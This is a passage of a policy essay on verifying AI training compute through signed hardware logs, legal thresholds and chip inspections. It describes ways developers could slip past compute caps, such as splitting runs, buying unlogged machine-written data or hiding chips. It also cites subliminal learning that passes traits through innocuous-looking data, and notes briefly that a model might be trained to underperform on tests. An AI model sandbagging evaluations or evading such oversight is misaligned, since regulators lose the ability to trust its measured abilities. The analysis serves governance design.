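| Data | Size | FLOPs behind it | FLOPs per byte | Allowance for 10²² FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation set, writing only | 40 MB | 7.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ | 540 GB |
| Smallest standard adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model | 6 MB | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.4 × 10¹² | 2.9 GB |
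| Full weights of the Llama-sized model | 810 GB | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10¹³ | 220 MB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, at one bit per attempt | 660 KB | 1.6 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 420 KB |
| Distillation set, including the teacher's training | 40 MB | 4 × 10²⁴ | 10¹⁷ | 100 KB |
| TinyLoRA with 13 parameters, at most | 26 bytes | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8.6 × 10¹⁷ | 12 KB |

(The row for the standard adapter assumes that each of the 320,000 attempts took 1,000 tokens.)

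### An allowance that would still mean something

The allowances in the table range from 12 kilobytes to 540 gigabytes, so no single number of bytes corresponds to a given amount of compute. The extreme cases need careful interpretation. For example, 12 kilobytes could hold about 450 of the 26-byte adapters, but nobody has shown that their benefits would add up.

Limiting outside data to 100 megabytes for a whole run would keep out a full set of weights. The Llama-sized model is 8,100 times larger than that, and a small piece of it would be useless without the rest. This would still be a useful protection, because learning from text has taken most of the compute in many models. On the assumptions above, for example, the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero took only about 0.4% as many operations as estimated for DeepSeek-R1 as a whole.

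That share may not stay small, because developers have moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning. If attempts averaged a million tokens on a model of the same size, each byte could represent 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and a single megabyte could represent more than twice the ceiling. So the allowance can't be both large enough for everyday use and small enough to exclude the product of a very large reinforcement-learning run. It would need a separate justification, such as evidence that files this small can add only limited ability.

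The log could add a fixed number of FLOPs to the total for each byte of unexplained data. At the rate for full weights, 100 megabytes would add 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, less than half a percent of the ceiling. Applying that rate to all 60 terabytes of training text would add 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, or 75 times the run's real total, so the rule could apply only to a small remainder that no auditor had approved. At the rate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, even 100 megabytes would add 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and put any run over the ceiling.

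### Can an auditor tell who wrote the text?

Petrie and Aarne's auditor is supposed to check that people produced the data, a condition that has become difficult for honest developers to meet. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022 and has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025.

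If the log had to include the causal past of all this text, a single page written by DeepSeek-R1 would put a new model at four times the treaty ceiling before it had done any training. The rule has to make an exception for machine-written text that a developer picks up from the web by accident, while still covering text that somebody generated for the purpose of training. The two can look identical. (How a law should treat synthetic training data is a separate matter.)

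Detection software makes too many mistakes to establish whether a single document was machine-written. Visokay and colleagues found that one detector, Binoculars, recognised only 15% of machine-written text in languages other than English. Another, Open Pangram, raised fewer false alarms than Binoculars on government and university sites but more on commercial ones. The researchers corrected for these errors statistically, using labelled examples and pages from before 2022. Even so, their estimates of the share of machine-written text in 2019 ranged from 0.8% to 4.9% across parts of the web. Hardly anyone was publishing such text then, so most of that is presumably error.

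Statistical correction works better for a whole dataset than for one document. An auditor could estimate the machine-written share of a developer's data from a sample and compare it with the share on the web. With a sample of 1,000 documents and a perfect detector, the estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points, so a dataset that was 60% machine-written would stand out. But a 40-megabyte distillation set is less than a millionth of a 60-terabyte dataset and wouldn't noticeably change the share.

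Some data can transmit a model's traits without any visible sign. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a student model on what was left. The student sometimes picked up the same preference, though an auditor reading the data would have seen only three-digit numbers.

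Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated this with 10,000 examples per dataset. In one setting, the share of a Qwen model's answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. But the effect depended on the size of the adapter, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also usually weakened or vanished if the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those used in training. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

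Subliminal learning is a poor way to carry the results of a large training run. If each example is about 100 bytes, the student model needed a megabyte of numbers to learn a preference for one animal, and that preference is hardly more than a few bits of information. None of these experiments transferred a skill such as solving maths problems. But the results count against any audit that relies on reading the data and finding it harmless.

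An auditor would do better to check where the data came from and when than to rely on a detector of machine-written text. If a file's digest was recorded before 2022, the file almost certainly contains no text from a modern language model. For newer data, the auditor could ask for purchase records or compare the data with an independent copy of the same web pages. A company that sells machine-written text could attach a certificate from its own interlocks, and the buyer's log would then include the operations used to generate the text.

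Developers would have little reason to ask for that certificate. Suppose a student model takes 10²³ FLOPs to train on text from a teacher that took 4 × 10²⁴. If the teacher's log comes with the text, the student's total is 4.1 × 10²⁴. If the same text arrives from outside and an auditor accepts it as human, the total is 10²³, which is 41 times lower. The merge rule therefore gives developers an incentive to get machine-written text from companies that don't keep a log.

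### Users who can't wait

A model that serves users receives outside data all the time, and nobody can audit a question before the model answers it. Suppose a rack serves 1,000 people who each send 500 bytes a minute. The rack would receive 720 megabytes a day and use up an allowance of 220 megabytes in less than eight hours. Recording a separate digest for every message would add 46 megabytes a day to the FLOP log, more than the entire log for a million accelerators. Recording one digest for each hour's messages would add only 768 bytes a day.

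Somebody chatting with a model might tolerate a five-second delay, but the same delay on every tool call would add nearly 17 minutes to a task in which an AI agent consulted outside tools 200 times.

It would be easier to separate the chips that serve users from those that train models. User input matters to the count mainly if it can affect a model that somebody later saves. The serving chips could load their weights from a certified file and accept unlimited input, as long as the training chips accepted only audited data from them. The interlocks already need a map of which devices may send data to which, and that map could include this rule. If somebody saved a model from the serving chips, the model's log would list the unexplained input.

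Developers want to learn from their users, and they could collect conversations and submit them for audit in batches. Reinforcement learning is harder to audit this way when the model practises on the live web or with outside tools, because the training chips must then receive responses within seconds. Such runs would need an allowance for outside data, or a recorded copy of the web inside the monitored system.

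Separation also leaves a model only partly covered while it is in use. A 500-byte message is 19 times the size of the 13-parameter adapter, so unexamined input could be enough to improve a model while it is running. The certificate for the weights would still be correct, but the model might perform better with that input than the weights would on their own.

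## What the count says about one model

Suppose every interlock works, auditors have accounted for all the outside data, and a saved model comes with a signed total of 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Under the European Union's rules, the model's training compute might be a sixth of that total, though most readers would assume the two were the same. The total might also leave out more than a fifth of the work the developer did to make the model. Both gaps come from how the count is defined, so better hardware wouldn't close them.

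### Possible and actual influence

One way to test whether some work influenced an output is to ask whether the output would have been different without that work.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and gets the answer 3. Chip B performs 1,000 operations, gets 7, receives A's answer and outputs the larger of the two, which is 7. The output would have been 7 even without A's work, so on this test only B's 1,000 operations count, although the log's total is 3,000.

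The log looks clearly wrong here, but the test also has problems. Nobody could know that A's answer would lose until A had computed it. If A had also produced 7, removing either chip's work would leave the output unchanged. By the test, neither chip would have mattered, although one of them had to produce the 7.

Applying the test to a real model would mean repeating the training once for every piece of work, leaving out that piece each time, so Petrie and Aarne count possible influence instead.

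Within a single training run, the two standards give nearly the same result. The chips average their parameter changes at every step, so removing one chip's share would alter the final weights, even if only in the last few digits. The difference comes from work outside the run, such as other jobs on the same chips or the use of other models to prepare the data.

Lawmakers mostly care whether the computation made the model more capable, which the count doesn't measure. An operation can change the last digit of a weight without improving the model.

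### Where the total is too high

History spreads through a cluster quickly. If 16,000 chips exchange logs in pairs, with new partners each round, 14 rounds are enough to give every chip an entry for every other. Averaging one set of parameter changes across the cluster has the same effect, and a routine network test could too. After that, a file saved from any chip carries the history of the whole cluster.

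A model's count includes all the work its chips have done since the operator last restarted them. Suppose an operator uses 16,000 chips for 30 days to serve customers and run unrelated research, then trains a small model on them for one hour without restarting them first. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, the chips perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in the 30 days and 2.3 × 10²² in the hour. The small model's count is then about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, more than 700 times the work that went into it.

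Operators can avoid this overcount by restarting the chips between jobs and loading only the files the next job needs. They would have good reason to, since the overcount makes their models look larger.

Restarting doesn't help with history that arrives through another model, and that model can pass its history on without writing even a sentence. If a large model reads a billion web pages and marks each one "keep" or "drop", it passes on only one bit per page, but a new model trained on the kept pages still inherits the large model's whole history.

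The size of the overcount depends on how large the earlier models are relative to the new one. Suppose each of a developer's models helps to prepare data for the next, and each takes four times as much compute to train as the one before. All the earlier models together add at most a third to the newest model's own training compute (a quarter, plus a sixteenth, and so on). But a small model trained on a large model's output can have a total dozens of times its own training compute. The overcount is therefore fairly mild for the largest models and worst for small models that a threshold would otherwise not cover.

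### Where the total is too low

Developers rarely get a large model right the first time. They try different settings on smaller runs, abandon some large runs partway through, and learn from both.

Suppose a developer makes 100 trial runs of 10²¹ FLOPs each to find the best learning rate, the setting that controls how far the parameters move at each step. A researcher looks at the charts, picks a value and types it in. The new run's log records a few bytes of outside data and none of the 10²³ FLOPs used in the trials. If a program inside the monitored system had picked the value, its message would have carried the logs of all 100 trials, and the count would have included those FLOPs even though the search and the resulting model were the same. As developers hand more of their research to AI agents, the count would include more of it under the same rules.

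The log also misses failed attempts at writing training text if the chip sends nothing afterwards, but this undercount is usually small. Suppose each chip writes 10,000 samples and sends on only those that pass a check, about one in ten. The log then misses only the failures after the chip's last success, which is about nine samples on average, or 0.09% of the work.

The loss is serious only when success is very rare. If one sample in a million passed, about 99% of the chips would send nothing, and the log would miss nearly all the work. (Chips that also train the model together would still exchange logs along with their parameter changes.)

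### One model under four rules

These gaps can add up to a large difference. Consider an invented developer that makes a model with 100 billion parameters in the following way:

- **Failed runs.** Researchers spend 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs on trial settings and abandoned runs. They keep the lessons and erase the rest.
- **Teacher.** The developer already has a 400-billion-parameter model, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train. This teacher writes 1 trillion tokens of text, and the developer discards three-quarters of them.
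- **Pre-training.** The new model trains on 10 trillion tokens, including the text that the developer kept. The chips repeat every forward pass to save memory.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes 2 trillion tokens of attempts at problems and learns from them. A separate reward model, which took 2 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, scores the attempts.

The developer restarts the chips between stages, and each chip that writes text sends some of it on. The table gives the totals in units of 10²⁴ FLOPs:

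| Work | Signed log | EU rules | California's rules | Developer's work on this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Training the teacher | 40.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Text written by the teacher | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Pre-training | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Repeated forward passes | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Training the reward model | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
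| **Total** | **50.6** | **8.4** | **7.6** | **13.6** |

(The legal columns involve some interpretation. The EU column treats the model's attempts as synthetic data, and the California column leaves out the teacher's text because the definition doesn't mention it.)

The EU's main threshold is 10²⁵ operations, or 10 in the table's units. The log's count for the model is five times that threshold, but the count under the EU's rules is 16% below it.

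If each session in the log had a label for its purpose, a verifier could account for part of the difference between the two figures. Subtracting the sessions that trained the teacher and the reward model leaves 10.4, still just over the threshold. The remaining difference comes from the repeated forward passes, which session labels can't separate because those passes ran on the same chips at the same time as the rest of pre-training. To subtract them, the verifier would need a record of the kernels or would have to calculate the repeated work from the model's design.

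The labels would also have to be trustworthy. If the developer could add them afterwards, it could attribute any inconvenient session to a reward model. Interlocks could require a label before a session starts and sign it along with the count, but somebody would still have to check that the work matched the label.

None of this is necessary if the log's total is low enough, but a high total is much harder to interpret. If the total were 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, the EU figure could exceed 10²⁵ only if the log had missed more than 10²⁴ FLOPs of work that the rules include.

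### The European rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs has "high-impact capabilities". Its provider, the company that puts it on the EU market, must then assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce this by evaluating models, restricting access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

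The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. According to its *Recital 111*, this includes activities meant to make the model more capable before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the details. They aren't binding on companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

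The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the work behind all 100. If it merges several models or starts from existing weights, it has to count the training behind those too. It can leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work;
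- research that helps only through lessons that people learn from it;
- training the parent models used in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models;
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

The log fits some of the Commission's approach well. It would normally include the discarded samples, and it would count a shared ancestor of merged models only once, a case the Commission doesn't address. Both systems treat failed experiments in much the same way, since lessons that reach the model only through people don't enter the log. Automated search is less clear, but the Commission's exemption covers lessons "learnt by humans", so a search run by a program may well count under both systems.

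The log would wrongly include distillation parents, reward models and recomputation. It would also include evaluations if their results went back to the training chips. Its most likely omission is the operations used to generate private synthetic text from a supplier outside the monitored system. The Commission wants those operations counted, but the log has only a digest and an amount of data, so the supplier would have to provide the number.

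Providers must estimate their compute before the main pre-training run begins, when there is no log to use yet, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The log would be more useful afterwards, since a provider that expects to stay below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life.

The Commission also lets a provider use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. The provider can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time, or calculate the operations from the model's design. In the worked example, the total is 10.4 with repeated passes and 8.4 without them. The difference is 19% of the larger figure, so both totals fall within the permitted error, but they are on opposite sides of the threshold. The need for standard methods is a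 theme of *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report on cumulative compute from the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

A separate rule covers companies that modify somebody else's model. As a guide, the European Commission treats the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Its *General FAQ* notes most fine-tuning will fall below this level.

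A signed total doesn't show how large a modification was relative to the original model. A total of 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations could be 1.0 × 10²⁵ for the original and 0.4 × 10²⁵ for the modification, which is 40% of the original. It could also be 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 0.2 × 10²⁵, which is 17%. The detailed log would show the split, provided that its labels identify the modifier's sessions.

A modifier that doesn't know the original's compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed limit instead. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOPs if the original is a systemic-risk model, and otherwise a third of 10²³ FLOPs, the level above which the Commission generally considers a language model to be general-purpose. With a fixed limit, the verifier needs only the modifier's own sessions.

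### The American rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

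A log passed along with the weights suits this rule because each modification adds entries to those of the original run, and a verifier doesn't need to work out a ratio. The log would have to include integer operations. It would also need labels identifying other models' training, because the definition covers changes to the model itself and doesn't mention teacher models or synthetic data. If a court decided that generating the training text was part of training, the worked example's total would rise from 7.6 to 8.4, still far below California's threshold of 100 in the same units.

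Some of the law's conditions don't depend on the operation count. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law defines "large" frontier developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law also covers companies that have only "initiated" the training of a frontier model, so a company can be covered well before its log reaches 10²⁶ operations.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute. It also covered any model distilled from such a model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

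New York's distillation clause covers a student model because of its teacher, whereas the EU lets a developer leave out the teacher's training. The log would suit New York's clause unusually well because the student's entries include the teacher's sessions. But a teacher that graded a few web pages would look the same in the log as one that wrote the whole training set, so a verifier would need a label for distillation. The verifier would also need price records to check the dollar amounts.

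Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used a threshold of 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The order didn't specify which stages of development to count, so nobody could say for certain which entries in a log were wrong.

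Inherited history would have been a serious problem under the lower threshold. If a small biology model used labels from a language model that took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, its log would start at 40 times the limit. A verifier would also have to know what kind of data the model was trained on. The digests in the log could help an auditor who had inspected the files confirm whether they were mostly biological.

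### The case for a compute threshold

Even a perfect count under a clear definition measures only how much arithmetic went into a model. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable criterion at present.

The main argument for using compute as a measure is convenience. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number, which companies can estimate fairly easily, even before training starts, when there isn't yet a model to test.

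A count is also harder for the model itself to distort, because a model that hides its abilities still has the same number of operations behind it. The obvious alternative is to test what a model can do, but a developer might train it to do badly on the tests. Petrie and colleagues describe making evaluations robust against this as a very difficult open problem.

A threshold also doesn't have to settle how a model is classified. In the EU, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can use benchmark results and design details to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof and can't meet it by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Used this way, compute is an easy first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, and a fair number of mistakes is acceptable.

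### The case against

Compute is a poor guide for specialised models. One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 10²⁴ FLOPs to train but can only transcribe speech. The Commission doesn't consider it general-purpose, even though it took ten times the compute of a typical general-purpose model at the lower threshold.

The larger problem is that a given amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that pace has continued, the requirement has fallen by a factor of about 9.5 in the 26 months since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs could now match one that needed 10²⁵ then. The range of halving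 times puts the factor anywhere from about 4 to 37, and the estimate covers only performance at predicting text.

Developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold catches a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months. The Commission has the power to update the threshold, and experts and EU governments had urged it to, but as of April 2026 it hadn't committed to doing so. In California, by contrast, the state's Department of Technology may advise the legislature to redefine who is covered, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

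Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because smaller training runs can now produce a given capability. But if the aim is to single out the most advanced models, the growing number above the threshold is a reason to raise it. Regulators have to decide whether they are worried about a fixed level of capability or about the most advanced models at any given time. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, so the European Commission expects the threshold to change over time.

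A model's performance can also depend on how much compute is spent using it. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's o3 on a set of visual puzzles. The model scored 75.7% in one configuration and 87.5% in another that used about 172 times as much compute. A certificate for the weights would have shown the same total in both cases.

Answering a question takes too little compute to notice next to training. If the model in the worked example writes one answer of 10,000 tokens, it uses 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. If it makes 1,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each and picks the best, it uses 2 × 10¹⁹, which is 10,000 times as much but only about two millionths of its training compute under the EU rules. An interlock could sign a log for the answer as well as for the weights, but that wouldn't help much, because a rack of 72 chips performs about 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs in a month. Unless the operator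 restarted it for each question, the compute spent on other people's questions would far exceed the compute spent on this one.

### Whether the teacher should count

Distillation is the case where the log's overcount may reflect capability better than the legal figure does. Leaving out the teacher's training, as the EU rules do, can make a capable student look like a minor model. Including all of it gives too high a figure unless the student has gained all of the teacher's capabilities. The student's real ability is somewhere between what the two figures suggest, but they don't show where.

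For a rule that triggers closer scrutiny, the higher figure is probably safer, since a provider with a harmless student can have it tested and argue that it is harmless. A hard ceiling, like the one in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, leaves less room for exceptions. If the ceiling applied to the log's total, it would ban nearly every small model that learned from a large one made before the treaty, including models that took only a few labels from the teacher. If it left the teacher out, developers could keep passing on the old models' abilities with very few operations counted against the ceiling.

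## What counts establish about a developer's total compute

Even if a treaty settles every question of definition, a developer could show a certificate below the ceiling for each model it has released and still have secretly trained a larger one. A certificate describes only the output it accompanies, so it gives no information about models the developer keeps to itself or about work on chips without a trusted component.

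Regulators and treaty partners want the much broader assurance that nobody has trained a model above the limit. Certificates alone can't provide it, because they don't rule out training runs that were never certified.

### From one model to every model

The broader claim follows if four things are true:

1. Every model the developer has shown has a certificate below the limit.
2. The verifier knows of every chip that could have done a significant share of the work.
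3. Each of those chips has reported all the operations it performed.
4. The operations that no certificate accounts for are too few to have produced another model above the limit.

The counting scheme supplies the certificates, but establishing a developer's total compute also requires a complete list of its chips and a report from every chip on the list, including those whose results the developer never released.

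To check the last condition, the verifier has to add the unexplained operations to the training total of the largest certified model and compare the sum with the limit, because a hidden model can start from a certified one. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOPs, a developer's largest certified model took 8 × 10²⁴, and 3 × 10²⁴ remain unexplained. If the developer used those operations to train that model further, the result took 1.1 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the limit.

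Two other rules could replace full reporting. The hardware could enforce a cap, or chips could run only certified weights. Both rules apply only to chips that carry the device, so the census is still necessary.

Even a ban on uncertified weights wouldn't show that nobody had trained a hidden model. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that people can copy a finished model without anyone noticing and run it on consumer graphics cards. The ban would, however, make it hard to serve millions of customers with a hidden model.

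Baker and colleagues divide the problem in much the same way. A verifier has to check the declared uses of compute, look for undeclared uses of known chips, and look for unknown chips. They argue that such a system is about as strong as its weakest check, since a violator would choose to evade that one. Small violations can also add up. A developer that hid 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs on known chips and 5 × 10²⁴ on unknown ones would exceed the limit, even if each amount alone looked tolerable.

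### The census

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and large data centres. The registry would also include chips without the trusted component, so that nobody could legally stockpile them in an unregistered building. National intelligence agencies would look for violations. Aarne and Petrie think the system could govern the most powerful models even if small amounts of compute stayed outside it.

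At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, one H100 performs 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs in 90 days. In that time, about 3,200 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOPs, and about 320 could reach the treaty draft's ceiling of 10²⁴. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If it shipped 2 million, a census that lost track of one in 6,000 of that year's chips alone could miss enough for a 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOPs. About 80 missing chips would be enough for a year-long run of the same size.

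The verifier also has to consider all chip owners together. Several companies could each lend a small share of their chips to one run, and an inspector who visited only one company would see little of it. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as if they had a single owner, which requires many more inspections.

### Reconciling one facility

For a known facility, the verifier can work out how many operations the chips could have performed and subtract the ones that have an explanation. Take 10,000 accelerators with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running for 90 days:

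10,000 × 10¹⁵ × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

Suppose the developer trained a base model there with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, made two specialised versions with another 3 × 10²⁴ each, and used 10²⁵ to serve customers.

| Item | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Most the facility could have performed | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Base model and two specialised versions | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Serving customers | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| **Unexplained** | **4.7 × 10²⁵** |

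To get the second row, the verifier needs the detailed logs, and should count each session once and include only the work done in this facility during these 90 days. Adding up the totals on the three certificates gives too high a figure, because the totals for both specialised versions include the base model's operations. The sum is 5.1 × 10²⁵, and subtracting it would account for 3 × 10²⁵ operations that never took place.

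The unexplained amount is almost five times a threshold of 10²⁵, even though this developer is honest. Most of it comes from time the chips spent waiting for data. Reconciling against peak speed can therefore clear a small facility, or one that was switched off, but not a busy facility of this size.

Trusted counters on every chip would remove most of the problem, because the verifier could replace the theoretical maximum with the measured total. The verifier would still have to allow for error in the counters. A 10% error at the facility's full capacity would be 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or 78% of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. That is barely accurate enough for this threshold, and the error is nearly eight times the treaty draft's ceiling. In a facility with 100,000 accelerators, the same percentage error would be 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, and the counters would have to be accurate to about 1.3% to keep the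 uncertainty below 10²⁵.

The error in the total depends heavily on whether the chips' counts are wrong in the same direction. If each of 10,000 counters were off by 10% in a random direction, the errors would largely cancel, leaving an error of about 0.1% in the total. A wrong assumption about number formats would push every count the same way, so those errors wouldn't cancel. Shared errors also build up over time. A facility with 7.8 × 10²⁴ unexplained FLOPs every quarter has 1.6 × 10²⁵ after two quarters, so a verifier has to carry the unexplained total forward from one inspection to the next.

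### Without trusted counters

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting with sensors outside the chip. One is to assume that the developer ran its declared work efficiently and calculate how many chip-hours it should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

The facility above has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. Its 3.1 × 10²⁵ declared operations are 40% of what the chips could have done at peak. If the verifier assumes that a competent developer reaches 45% of peak, the declared work would take 19.2 million chip-hours, leaving 2.4 million. At the same rate, the developer could have run 3.9 × 10²⁴ undeclared operations in that time.

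If the verifier assumes 55% instead, the hidden work could be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is over the threshold. Each percentage point between the assumed and actual utilisation adds about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOPs to the unexplained total. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming, so an honest developer with mediocre engineers would look suspicious. They suggest that the verifier could help such a developer run its programs more efficiently, though rivals may be reluctant to help each other this way.

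Another option is to estimate operations from power use, but this alone can leave more than a whole chip's worth of work unexplained for every chip. The third is to compare the pattern of power use and data traffic with the pattern the declared work should produce. This requires either running the work on similar trusted hardware or modelling it well enough to predict the pattern.

Sorting jobs into training and other work is easier. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power, network traffic and memory use. Nobody had systematically tested them against developers who were trying to disguise their work. Even a small error rate could leave a lot of compute mislabelled at this scale. If the classifier mislabelled 5% of the facility's capacity, that would be 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs at peak speed.

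### A cap enforced by the hardware

The chips could stop when they reach the limit, instead of leaving violations to be found afterwards. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include tamper-proof FLOP caps in a proposed "Compute Pause Button", alongside chip registries and export controls. They concede that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, aren't ready to deploy.

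The cap has to apply to the merged log because each chip does only a small part of a large run. Each interlock would add up the entries in its log whenever the log changed, and block its chip's output once the total reached the cap. Chips that train a model together exchange logs at every step, so they would all stop at nearly the same time. If 16,000 chips ran at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, they would reach a cap of 10²⁵ FLOPs after about 18 days. With ten-second steps, they might overshoot it by 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, less than a thousandth of a percent.

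The operator could then erase the chips' memory and restart them for other work. But it couldn't continue training the same model, because the full log would come with the weights. (If the weights arrived without the log, the rules for outside data would apply, including any delay.) An interlock would also have to block incoming data that would push its own log over the limit. Otherwise one message from a chip at its limit could halt a chip doing unrelated work.

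Finished models would reach the cap too. Suppose a model took 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train and then serves customers on a rack of 72 chips, which adds 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs a month. The rack would reach the cap after about 40 days, and the operator would have to restart it and reload the weights, which is more a nuisance than a serious obstacle.

The harder objection is that a developer can split its work into separate tasks, each below the cap. If the tasks build on one another, the merge rule adds their counts together. But if the developer trains 20 specialist models from scratch, each on different data and with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, every model is under the cap even though the developer has used 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOPs in total.

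Whether a developer is cheating by building 20 weaker specialist models instead of one large model depends on what the limit is for. If the danger comes from a single very capable model, the 20 may be fine. But if the specialists can together do as much as the large model, the limit hasn't achieved its purpose. Operation counts can't show whether this is the case, because they don't measure how the models' capabilities combine.

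The merge rule would at least apply when the specialists worked together. If one sent its answer to another, the receiving chip's log would reach 1.8 × 10²⁵, and the cap would block it. But the cap would also block someone from using one permitted model to translate text for another. A regulator could exempt chips that only serve finished models, but then the cap would no longer stop the 20 specialists from working together.

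A cruder way to close the gap would be to ration operations. O'Gara and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which a chip operates only while it holds a valid licence. If each licence allowed a fixed number of operations, the regulator could limit a developer's total computation on licensed chips, however the developer divided the work. But in the example facility, serving customers alone takes 10²⁵ FLOPs every 90 days, so a ration low enough to rule out a prohibited training run would also shut down much of the business.

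### Inspecting the training history

Shavit proposes a different kind of evidence, a record of how each model was trained. It would work as follows:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip briefly pauses the work and records a digest of the part of the model held in memory.
2. The developer keeps the matching weights, along with a "training transcript" containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
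3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the digests.
4. For each digest, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. A trusted computer then reruns parts of the training to check it.

Besides a compute total, an authentic transcript would show a verifier what data the model learned from and how much of the training used reinforcement learning. Inspectors could also test the model. These checks would run on protected hardware, or on a machine both sides had secured, so the developer wouldn't have to hand over its secrets.

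Shavit's formula gives the number of chips to inspect. Suppose each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, so that it has a 95% chance of holding at least one from the past 30 days. In the 10,000-chip facility, performing 10²⁵ FLOPs in 30 days would take at least 39% of the chips. A randomly chosen chip would then have about a 37% chance of holding evidence, so inspecting five chips a month would give almost a 90% chance of finding at least one that holds evidence. The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from the first 10²⁵ operations isn't evidence of a violation. The verifier can compensate by setting the detection threshold at half the legal limit.

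Shavit assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOPs with 90% probability would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Lowering the limit to 10²⁴ FLOPs would require about ten times as many. These figures are calculated from the formula rather than measured in a trial.

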